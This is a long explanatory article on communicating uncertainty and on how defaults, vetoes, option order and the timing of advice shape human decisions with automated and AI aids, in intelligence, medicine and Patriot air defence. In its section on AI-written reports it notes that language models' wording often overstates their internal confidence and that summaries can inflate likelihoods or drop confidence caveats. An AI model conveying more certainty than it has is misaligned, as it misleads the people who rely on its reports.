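| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
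| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

NATO has a third scale, which Mandel and Irwin (2021) reproduce in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. It has five terms, and "even chance" covers everything from 40% to 60%. An event with a 42% chance is therefore "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and an "even chance" in a NATO report. All three analysts would be following their rules, but a minister might well prepare for a "realistic possibility" and ignore an "unlikely" event. The British term also conflicts with Kent's rule against strengthening "possible", although the stated range removes much of the ambiguity that worried him.

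### Likelihood and confidence

Both countries ask analysts to describe two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Analytic confidence, usually rated high, moderate or low, describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, including the quality of the sources. Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

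Suppose analysts estimate a 30% chance of an attack on a port. Their report tells the harbour commander that an attack is unlikely and that they have high confidence in this judgement. By "high confidence" they mean only that the estimate rests on good evidence and that further reporting is unlikely to change it much. The commander combines the two statements, concludes that the analysts are sure there will be no attack, and sends half the guards home. If the estimate is sound, about three in ten such reports will precede an attack.

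A commander who must decide tonight should treat a 30% estimate as 30%, even if analysts have low confidence in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure. Low confidence matters more when the commander can wait, because another day of surveillance might move the estimate to 10% or 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser take up the question because of the search for Osama bin Laden. In 2011, officials' estimates of the probability that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing.

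The rule about separate sentences grew out of complaints from senior readers. According to a 2019 research note from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence officers, it did not end the confusion. One reason is that weak evidence should affect both the probability analysts state and their confidence in it. The note gives the example of a nonsensical report in which analysts write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. Evidence that weak usually cannot justify a probability as high as 95%.

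Numerical ranges seem to clarify probability phrases but not confidence levels. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave participants reports on three overseas military operations and asked them to estimate probabilities and say whether they would approve or delay each operation. In experiments with 275 and 796 people, numerical ranges helped participants interpret the probability phrases, but they still misread the confidence levels, even when the ranges were wider for lower confidence. In a third experiment with 510 people, explaining why the analyst was uncertain brought approval more into line with the confidence level. "Low confidence, because the report rests on one source" may therefore be more useful than "low confidence" alone.

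The Defense Intelligence Agency had a similar experience in 1976, as Marchio (2014) recounts in *If the Weatherman Can*. It added percentages for likelihood and letters from A to C for confidence in the sources, and then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters, which the agency dropped. (The readers who ignored the survey may have ignored the percentages too.)

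The confidence figure an AI system displays is what an intelligence analyst would call likelihood. If an analyst copies "90% confidence" into a report, readers may think the judgment rests on good sources, when the figure may be based on one blurred photograph.

### Printing the numbers beside the words

An official scale helps only if readers look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, most of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant. The researchers randomly varied how participants could see the probability ranges in Directive 203.

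| Where the official range appeared | Overlap between the reader's range and the official one | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that opened when the mouse was over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link to the table opened it. Earlier experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, using sentences from climate reports, found the same pattern with worse scores. In one of them, according to Wintle and colleagues, best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with a separate table and 30% with the range in the sentence. The climate scale is harder to follow because its categories overlap.

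An agency might not need the words if the numbers alone convey the probability. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, who read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Among those who first saw the full NATO scale, 40% gave a best estimate inside the official range when the forecast used only a word. This rose to 69% when the forecast used the range, with or without the word.

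When people saw only the word, their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. The wording of the task may have contributed, because the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. "Half" was the only quantity in the sentence, and some people may have repeated it. The numerical formats still did better after Mandel and Irwin removed everyone who had answered about 50%, although the advantage was smaller.

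In both experiments, readers who could see the range could do well by copying it. The results show that brackets convey the writer's meaning, and so address the problem Kent ran into in 1951, but they don't show that readers then make better decisions. Most participants were also lay people, though professionals have trouble too. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a network chart and asked how likely each person on it was to belong to an insurgent group. The chart showed the strength of each link by an English probability term, a shade of grey or the thickness of a line. Participants judged the intended probabilities better from words than from thickness, with no clear difference between words and shades. Their estimates varied widely in every format and did not fully follow the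 official scales.

Another approach is to fit the scale to the readers. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues developed a method in which people rate how well a phrase describes each probability from 0 to 100%. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used such judgements to build scales that people understood better than the official ones. This reduces the average mismatch, but when readers disagree about what a phrase means, the scale still won't match some of their interpretations.

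Agencies have long resisted numbers because they seem more precise than the evidence justifies. PHIA still gives this as its reason for using words. The objection is weaker when the number is given as a range, and experience in Canada suggests that analysts can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which Alan Barnes had his intelligence unit print scores out of ten beside its probability words. His analysts resisted at first, but he reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements. No comparison group worked without the numbers, so the evidence for this effect is Barnes's own account.

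### The advice hidden in a word

Kent had noticed that probability words also suggest an attitude. A 30% chance of something important can matter a great deal, but the word for it on his chart is "improbable", which suggests that it can be ignored. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose success was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probability.

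*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. A phrase like "a realistic possibility of attack" is therefore descriptive in form but can work a little like prescriptive advice. This is awkward for intelligence services, whose analysts are supposed to leave policy to others. As with the surgeon who mentions survivors rather than deaths, the implied recommendation is worth following only if the analyst intended it.

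### When an AI writes or shortens the report

The experiments on probability phrases used forecasts from people, so applying their results to AI takes some inference. There is little direct evidence about AI in this chain.

Software can easily attach the official word to any number, but it is much harder to ensure that the events a model calls "likely" happen 55% to 80% of the time, because language models' confidence is often poorly calibrated. A model that uses Directive 203's terms without being well calibrated could make a guess look like a careful estimate.

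*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the certainty of a model's wording matches signs of its internal certainty. The study covered seven open models, all well behind today's leading systems, and did not use the intelligence scale. It rated both kinds of certainty from 0 to 1 for each reasoning step, then scored the step as one minus the gap between them. For example, a step with a wording certainty of 0.9 and an internal certainty of 0.6 would score 0.7.

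The models' wording matched their internal confidence poorly, and training models to reason did not in itself improve the match. One small DeepSeek model solved 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and only 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but the decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. This comparison is rough, because the decisiveness scores average over every step of the reasoning, and many steps may be sound even when the final answer is wrong. The three measures of internal confidence also disagreed, giving 0.86, 0.67 and 0.70 for another model, QwQ-32B, on graduate-level science questions. A developer who wanted a model's words to match its real confidence would first have to decide which measure to use.

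A summary can distort a judgement even if every word in it comes from the original. Suppose a report states that a brigade has likely moved to the border and that, if it has, it will likely receive bridging equipment within a week. A model shortens this to "The brigade will likely receive bridging equipment at the border within a week". On the American scale each "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the chance that both things happen is between 30% and 64%, or about 46% if both probabilities are near the middle of the range. The summary therefore presents a roughly even chance as likely. Human editors make this mistake too, but a model can repeat it across thousands of reports.

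Confidence statements are especially easy to lose. Directive 203 keeps them out of the sentence that gives the likelihood, so a summary that keeps only that sentence drops the warning about weak sources. Numbers may survive better than words. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found that in retellings of messages from official documents, numbers were more likely than words to convey the uncertainty accurately. A program can also check more easily whether a summary has kept a percentage than whether "may well" still means what it did.

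Experiments on AI advice to analysts mostly leave these questions open. One experiment on military cyber intelligence, which varied several factors at once, gave 156 participants either no aid or one of three aids against automation bias: questions that challenged the AI's conclusion, prompts to think of alternative scenarios, or help with probabilities. The challenging questions worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over no aid, and helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. That is a large gain, but overall accuracy can't show whether participants relied on the AI more appropriately. The experiment also didn't test different ways of wording the AI's conclusions.

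The evidence on senior readers of intelligence reports is about what they say they would trust. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how to communicate uncertainty in intelligence produced with AI. Decision-makers were more willing to trust such intelligence when sources that did not use AI supported it, according to a summary of the findings by techUK (2024), a British trade association. This is sensible if the sources are independent, but a human report based on an earlier AI summary would only appear to confirm the AI-produced intelligence. The paper also recommended that PHIA develop standard terms for the limitations of AI. Neither PHIA's guide to uncertainty nor its common analytical standards, both published the following March, mentions AI.

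## Default options and the effort of overriding them

A default is the option that takes effect if the operator does nothing, whereas a recommendation has no effect until the operator acts on it. If a busy doctor ignores a message suggesting a palliative care referral, the patient isn't referred. But if the software will make the referral in two days unless the doctor cancels it, the patient is referred even if the doctor ignores the message.

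Defaults and recommendations can exist without each other. A prescription form may open with "30 tablets" because a programmer typed it in, even if nobody recommends 30. Defaults also make reliance harder to interpret. An operator who accepts a recommendation has at least noticed it, but one who leaves a default in place may have agreed with it or may never have looked at it.

### Consent, veto and the pre-filled form

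In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank set out a ten-level scale of ways to divide work between a person and a computer. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists the options | Nothing happens |
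| 3 | Narrows the options down | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in time | The computer acts |

Level 5 of automation is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. The advice can be identical at both levels, but if the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Above level 6, the computer acts without waiting for a response.

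A pre-filled form combines management by consent with management by exception. A prescription needs a doctor's signature, but the number in the quantity box stands unless the doctor changes it. The doctor can therefore approve the prescription without having thought about the number.

### Why people leave defaults in place

There are three common explanations for why people keep default options. The first is effort, since changing a default takes time and attention. The second is implied endorsement, where the operator assumes that whoever set the default had a good reason, much as a patient may read advice into a surgeon's choice of words. The third is that the default becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives. For example, cancelling a default referral may feel like taking something away from the patient, even to a doctor who would never have ordered it.

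Experiments could separate the effects of effort, endorsement and the reference point. If effort matters, more people should keep the same default when overriding it takes more clicks. If endorsement matters, the default should lose influence once operators learn that the computer picked it at random. A researcher could isolate the reference point by describing one option as the current plan, saying that it was picked at random, and requiring one click for either choice. Any remaining preference for the current plan could not come from effort or endorsement.

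If doctors keep a default number only because changing it takes effort, a designer could solve the problem by making the override quicker, but this would do little for a doctor who believes that the hospital's experts chose the number.

### Default quantities in medical records

Much of the medical evidence comes from opioid prescriptions. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 36 primary care and emergency sites in New York. Half got a default of 10 tablets for new prescriptions, while the others kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank box. The trial covered 21,331 patients.

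| | New default: before | New default: after | Old settings: before | Old settings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 38.3% | 54.1% | 28.4% | 36.0% |
| Median tablets | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Mean tablets | 32.2 | 25.3 | 45.1 | 34.7 |

After adjustment for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the new default raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 9.2). Small prescriptions also became more common at the sites that changed nothing, so about half of the rise at the sites with the new default would probably have happened anyway.

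Bachhuber and colleagues also estimate that the default cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. This estimate is less certain, because the raw average fell more at the sites with the old settings, and the default's effect appears only after adjustment.

Overall, the default had no significant effect on repeat prescriptions or hospital visits. But in an exploratory analysis, it raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points more, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more, for the most tightly controlled opioids than for the others. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients prescribed the most tightly controlled opioids.

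A trial by Montoy and colleagues, reported by Physician's Weekly, randomly set the default quantity at two emergency departments to blank, 5, 10 or 15 tablets. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default raised the quantity prescribed by 0.19 tablets. The increase would have been one full tablet if clinicians had always accepted the default, so they evidently overrode it often. Even so, raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets to the average prescription.

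In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, two emergency departments replaced manual entry with a default of 10 tablets. Prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Those for 11 to 19 fell by two-fifths, from 33.5% to 20.1%, while those for 20 fell by less than a third, from 22.8% to 16.1%. This pattern fits the effort explanation. Accepting the default saves the same small amount of typing whatever number the doctor wanted, so a doctor who wanted 12 has more reason to accept it than one who wanted 20. However, the pattern would also fit if doctors took the default as a recommendation, since a doctor who wanted 12 might defer to it more readily.

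When an electronic health record has no default, the prescriber has to make a choice. Bachhuber and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this approach, which had mixed results. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report that opioid prescribing fell at one emergency department.

The wider evidence on such changes to hospital records is encouraging but weak. The systematic review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found that 19 of 24 interventions, 9 of which changed a default, reportedly improved care. Only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias.

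### When an algorithm picks the patient

Most of this evidence concerns fixed defaults. A doctor who knows that every form opens at 10 tablets knows that the number wasn't chosen for a particular patient. If an AI chose a different number for each patient, doctors would probably see the default as a stronger recommendation, and the AI's errors would be harder to anticipate.

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 American hospitals that used fixed criteria based on age and diagnosis to identify eligible patients. When the software ordered a consultation by default, 43.9% of these patients had one, compared with 16.6% when clinicians had to order it. The length of hospital stays, the trial's main outcome, did not change. Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according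 to the National Institute on Aging. More than half of the patients still had no consultation under the default, perhaps because the trial did not require hospitals to add palliative care staff.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, used an algorithm that scored patients with advanced cancer on risk factors adapted from national guidelines. At seven clinics, clinicians received a message about each patient who scored high enough. Unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a palliative care visit. At eight other clinics, clinicians made referrals as usual. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at the first seven clinics had a visit, compared with 8.3% at the others.

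Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients, about one in ten. Of the remaining 265 patients, only 63% agreed to a visit. Patients have their own reasons for refusing, but they also had to give the nurse an answer, while clinicians could let a referral through by not replying.

The trial can't show how often clinicians would catch a wrong default, because research staff checked the charts first and removed patients whose scores were wrong. Along with the default, clinicians who opted out had to give a reason, and the nurse raised the subject with the patient instead of the clinician. Avoiding that conversation may have mattered more to clinicians than saving a few clicks. Fewer of the patients who died had cancer drugs in their last two weeks (6.5% against 16.1%), but the trial found no improvement in quality of life.

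*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which a machine-learning model identified cancer patients at high risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly list of these patients. Unless they opted out, they also got a text message on the day of each appointment reminding them to consider discussing the patient's goals. Recorded conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients. The clinicians also received emails comparing them with their peers, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the default. The default covered only the reminder. Clinicians still had to start the conversation, and they recorded no conversation in about 85% of these encounters during the intervention.

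### Drafts written by AI

An AI-drafted reply to a patient works like a pre-filled form. A clinician has to send it, but any text the clinician doesn't change is sent as the AI wrote it.

Clinicians often reject AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used the drafts 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that adoption was low and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

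The effort explanation predicts this, because a draft saves work only if checking it is quicker than writing from scratch. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which the drafts often created more editing than they saved. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, which found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying and wrote longer replies. The physicians rewrote the substance but kept the pleasantries, so a draft can shape the final text even when the clinician disagrees with much of it.

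Medical notes are riskier because other clinicians will rely on them. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers have trouble spotting omissions because they have to notice what isn't on the page. If the software leaves out an allergy, the default is a note without it. AI-drafted orders could do more direct harm, but most of this research is about messages and notes.

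### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first loss. The Tornado was descending towards its base, and the device that should have identified it as friendly had probably lost power. The Patriot's display showed it as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

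The summary lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. By this account, the crew launched the missile, so requiring their consent would not have saved the Tornado. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked the codes for one of the two identification checks, so they could check the system against little besides its own display. The American investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

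Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports another incident, in which a crew left their Patriot on automatic while they took cover and it targeted an American F-16. The system still allowed a veto, but nobody was there to use it. The F-16's pilot fired at the battery.

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led a study of the losses, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders tried to add a safeguard after the Tornado's loss. They left the system on automatic but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were on automatic, the order launched the missile that destroyed the F/A-18.

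The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the official summary gives a different account. In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch. Hawley's account could explain that order, since he regards the instruction to ready the launchers as equivalent to an order to fire. If he is right, the safeguard had made a routine preparation count as consent to launch, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

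The official reviews criticised the reliance on automation. An Army briefing recommended operating Patriots manually, according to Government Executive. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were only nine engagements with enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriots shot down only about one in 20,000 of those flights, but these friendly-fire incidents accounted for 2 of the 11 American Patriot engagements. The board called for more operator control.

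### Choosing what happens when nobody decides

Suppose that operators who reach a decision in time would reach the same one under either arrangement. Consent and veto then differ only in the cases where nobody decides. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is right, M the harm from failing to take a right action, and F the harm from taking a wrong one. In an undecided case, requiring consent costs p·M on average and allowing only a veto costs (1 − p)·F. The veto arrangement does less harm when

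p/(1 − p) > F/M.

Nine of the 11 engagements were right and two were wrong, which puts the left side at 4.5. By that count, firing by default was better unless shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But all nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. One of the two errors was also against a supposed ballistic missile, and the other was the only engagement of a supposed radar-homing missile. These are far too few engagements to establish the ratio, but they suggest using different defaults for different targets.

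Hawley also thinks automatic operation is sometimes appropriate, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. After the second loss, the Air Force required its specific approval for every Patriot shot, which he thinks effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Kahn and colleagues, comparing the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, argue that armed forces can use similar automation very differently, and that the Army's procedures rely more on the machine while the Navy's rely more on the human.

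The formula leaves out any effect the default has on operators who do consider the case. If the default also sways them, as it would if they took it as an endorsement, vetoes will stop fewer wrong actions than the formula predicts.

### What a veto requires

Whether a veto keeps a human in control depends on how long the operator has and what they can find out in that time. Developers and officials often say it does, but Cummings and colleagues put the time for a Patriot veto at about 15 seconds, which they consider too short to sort out false targets or check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. The Tornado's crew had about a minute, and press accounts of Lavender describe approvals within seconds. To veto an action, an operator has to notice that it is pending, understand it, find evidence against it and decide to overrule the system, all within the time available.

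Overriding a default is harder when people have long quiet periods or too much to watch. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, people supervising 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles performed significantly worse than those supervising 8 or 12, even though they gave only high-level instructions. Giving people a veto over every decision therefore leaves them less attention for each one.

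More time doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. The cancer clinicians had 48 hours and could consult the patient's records, but the 90% of referrals they let through could include both careful approvals and unread messages. Planted errors would distinguish the two, as they would with rubber-stamped targets. If operators stop very few of these errors before the deadline, the veto adds little to what the machine would do alone. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army changed its training and procedures after 2003, but he wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned.

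## The order of options and the moment the advice appears

Even without a default, the order in which software presents options and advice can influence what operators decide. This includes the position of options in a list, such as which of five diagnoses is at the top, and when the advice appears. Operators see the advice before recording a judgement in an AI-first design and afterwards in a human-first design.

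The usual explanation for both effects is anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay too close to whatever came first, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may start from it and adjust too little as the evidence comes in. In a human-first design, the doctor answers before seeing the AI's advice, so anchoring would lead the doctor to give that advice too little weight.

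An operator may also favour the top option for reasons other than anchoring. One who stops at the first acceptable option will seldom reach the fifth, and another may assume that the software lists its best option first. Telling operators that a list is alphabetical should correct that assumption, but it won't help those who stop at the first acceptable option.

### A route already on the map

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots replan flights around storms. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had the same tools, but a suggested route was already on the map when each case opened.

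On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a bad route, east between two severe thunderstorms, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. On a flight from the Portland area to the Chicago area, its suggestion was reasonable.

| | Drew their own | Could ask for a route | Saw a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
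| San Antonio: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chicago: chose the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chicago: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a technical report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.30). The Chicago flight is better evidence that the suggestions changed pilots' choices, although the suggestions did no harm there.

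Limited search is a plausible explanation for the Chicago flight, where none of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes worked out an alternative on the other side of the storm. It doesn't fit the San Antonio flight, where the pilots who saw an automatic suggestion explored the most and four of them still took the bad route. The suggestion worked much like a default for several pilots, who had worked out a western route, rejected it because of turbulence near the end, and gone back to the computer's suggestion without asking whether the storms beside it might grow.

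Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this and argue that each tool changed what the pilots looked at. Pilots who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in near the storm to choose the next leg, and at that scale it was natural to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots who were given a finished route saw it on a national map, where it looked fine.

The suggestions also had benefits. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes turned south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots with computer routes, 19 went north. Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They warn that pilots might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed.

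### Why a ranking is advice

Hospitals can use AI to sort scans waiting for a radiologist. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, one shows a brain bleed, and each takes six minutes to read. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the patient with the bleed waits 57 minutes on average. If an AI spots the bleed and moves the scan to the top, the wait disappears. If the AI misses it and puts the scan at the bottom, the patient waits 114 minutes. With an AI that catches 90% of bleeds, the average wait falls to about 11 minutes, but one in ten patients with a bleed waits twice as long as the old average.

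To detect the harm in this example, the hospital would have to record how long patients with serious findings waited, including those the AI ranked low. Counting how often radiologists override the AI would not reveal it, because the radiologist never sees a recommendation to reject.

A ranked list is advice about where to look first, even if it recommends nothing else. When there isn't time to examine every case, it also determines which ones are skipped. If analysts can examine only 30 of 200 possible targets in a day and follow the ranking, they leave the bottom 170 unexamined. This may be a good use of their time, but it means nobody has judged those 170 cases.

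Ranking also hides how strong each case is. The first target on a list might have a 95% chance of being valid, or a 40% chance if the others are weaker. An officer who sees only the order can't tell which. Showing the probability beside each target would help, if the probabilities are calibrated.

Somebody also has to choose how to sort the list. For a patient with chest pain, a list sorted by likelihood might put a strained muscle first and a heart attack fourth. A list sorted by danger would put the heart attack first, even though the probabilities are the same. A doctor who doesn't know the sorting rule could draw the wrong conclusion from either list.

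People readily assume that a list runs from best to worst, even when it isn't ranked. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had a customised version of GPT-4 list five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps, which it was not told to rank. The researchers counted the first three steps as its top recommendations when they scored the AI's own performance. They acknowledge that this was an assumption, and a busy clinician would probably make the same one.

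Clinicians in the trial had to name only three diagnoses and three steps, and the longer AI lists were meant to broaden their thinking. But each extra option helps less than the one before. If five diagnoses have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 3%, the first three cover 80% of cases, and the last two add only 8 percentage points while giving the clinician two more possibilities to check. The extra options are most useful when they include a rare but dangerous condition.

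### Panels of AI advisers

An operator can also consult several AI systems about one case. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 crowd workers advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants answered first, then saw the AIs' predictions and reasons one after another, and could change their answers.

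With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for incomes and from 64% to 68% for dating, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

In theory, five should have helped more. If the advisers make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are

(0.7/0.3)^m,

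where m is the majority's margin. A 3–2 split has a margin of one, so it is worth exactly as much as a single adviser. The table compares this ideal with how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Verdict | Chance that the majority is right, if errors are independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
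| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People gave more weight to larger majorities, as they should. But they followed a 3–2 majority less often than they followed a single AI, perhaps because they noticed the two dissents. Some of this caution may have been sensible, since cases that divided the AIs were probably harder.

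People often followed a unanimous panel of AIs even when it was wrong. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of this effect to pressure to conform. They also tried giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone with 88 more people, but this made no significant difference to accuracy.

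The AIs were also less independent than they looked, because all of them were simple models trained on the same 500 examples. They were therefore likely to share mistakes. A hospital that asks three similar language models about a patient may have the same problem. Anyone who assumed the models were independent would be 93% certain when they agreed, but their agreement could be little more reliable than one model's answer. Before buying several models, the hospital could check how often they are wrong about the same cases.

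### AI-first and human-first radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when AI advice appears, using 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and checked every one for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this advice from the start, while the other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority decision of a separate group of 10 to 13 radiologists.

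| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

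On the clearest findings, seeing the AI first added 2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4 when it was wrong. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, but taken at face value, they mean that seeing the AI first helps overall only if the AI is right more than 67% of the time. The AI was right far more often than that, so seeing it first gave slightly better results overall.

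The red triangles seem to have mattered more than the confidence figures. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings with an AI confidence of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those at 60% to 65%. Human-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. The evidence in the X-rays can't change much over a few points of confidence, so the larger jump in the AI-first group probably came from the triangle.

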